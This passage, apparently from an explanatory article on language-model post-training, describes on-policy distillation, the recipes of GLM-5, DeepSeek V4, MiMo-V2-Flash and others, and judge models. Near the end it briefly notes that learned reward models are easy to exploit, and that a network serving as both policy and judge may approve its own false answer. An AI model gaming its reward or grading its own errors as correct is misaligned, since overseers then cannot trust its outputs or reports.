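| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The update makes the first token more likely and the second much less likely, and leaves the third alone. A verifiable reward would have given all three the same credit. Averaged over the student's own samples, this advantage equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so the update moves the student towards the teacher's whole distribution.

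On-policy distillation descends from DAgger, with a network as the expert. A human expert would have to answer thousands of questions, but a teacher network can score every token of every response. The method combines the detailed guidance of imitation learning with reinforcement learning's use of the model's own output. However, it needs a teacher that already has the skill, and somebody still has to train that teacher with a reward.

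GLM-5 instead uses the method to recover skills lost during training. Its developers train a single model through SFT and successive rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for tasks that require operating software, and for general conversation. Later rounds erode skills from earlier ones, so in a final stage the model learns from versions of itself saved at the end of earlier stages, using prompts from the corresponding stage. These saved versions act as teachers and supply the advantage, so one response per prompt is enough, where GRPO needed 32.

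### How well distillation combines skills

After distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash scored higher than the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, mostly by less than 1 point. It scored 6.3 points lower on a web-search test and 3.9 lower on creative writing, where the best "teacher" was the student itself before distillation. By default, Xiaomi adds an ordinary reward to the advantage, which could explain how a student surpasses its teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes distillation from seven specialists with all rewards switched off at this stage.

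Developers disagree about how much information to take from the teacher. GLM-5 and Motif 3 use only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this made the gradient noisy and training often unstable, so V4 compares the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe the same comparison, the first for merging twelve specialists and the second for merging two.

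The relation between teacher and student may matter more. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on Xiaomi's method, compared a version based on the sampled token with one based on the most probable tokens. The two performed about equally well when all the teachers had started from the same model as the student. When a stronger model of different origin replaced the mathematics teacher, training became unstable with both versions, and the one based on the most probable tokens collapsed after about 18 steps.

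*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared the method with ordinary SFT on the teachers' responses, using a student with 1.7 billion parameters. With teachers of the same size, both recovered nearly all of the specialists' skill. With 8-billion-parameter teachers, the results on a set of agent tasks diverged:

| Training | Specialist skill recovered | Loss on other tasks |
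|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' responses | 99.3% | 14.8 points |
| On-policy distillation | 73.3% | 3.3 points |

A large teacher writes responses that a small student would seldom produce. SFT trains the student to imitate them, which weakens its other abilities. On-policy distillation trains the student only on responses it writes itself, so the student changes less but also learns less. This fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that training on a model's own samples causes less forgetting. It also suggests that on-policy distillation is best suited to merging closely related models, which is how the large developers use it.

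Distillation also makes it harder to trace a behaviour to its cause. A student trained like Motif 3 receives no reward in its last stage, but it imitates models that were trained with reinforcement learning. People studying text-davinci-002, which learned from other models' samples, had the same difficulty.

### Where human comparisons remain

Human judgements are now used mainly for tasks that no program can check. DeepSeek describes RLHF, with its "extensive human annotation", as the traditional approach to such tasks. V4 replaces the usual reward model with a language model that reads a response and a rubric, reasons about the response and then scores it. The same network serves as both policy and judge, and DeepSeek trains it for both roles by reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to combine the two in 2019 but could not keep one network good at both tasks. DeepSeek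 reports better results from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". However, if the network has learned something false, it may give a false answer as the policy and then approve that answer as the judge.

Z.ai kept learned reward models for GLM-5's general training, alongside rules and judge models that write out their reasoning. Rules are precise but cover few qualities. Learned reward models score consistently but are easy to exploit, while the judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. Z.ai also added responses written by human experts, because models trained only on model-written text tended to become wordy and formulaic. The experts supply examples of good style, which is closer to writing demonstrations than to comparing responses.

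Beam's developers, who published their report in November 2026, used one specialist model for helpfulness, safety and conversation, and a separate one for reasoning and agent tasks. In such a design, all the influence of human preferences on the final model can come through a single teacher.

These recipes come mostly from organisations that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their main models, and the RLHF Book notes that leading research in this field often stays hidden inside large technology companies. OpenAI disclosed that user ratings were among its reward signals in 2025, but only after the GPT-4o update failed. No comparable account shows how much weight such signals have in the closed models of 2026.
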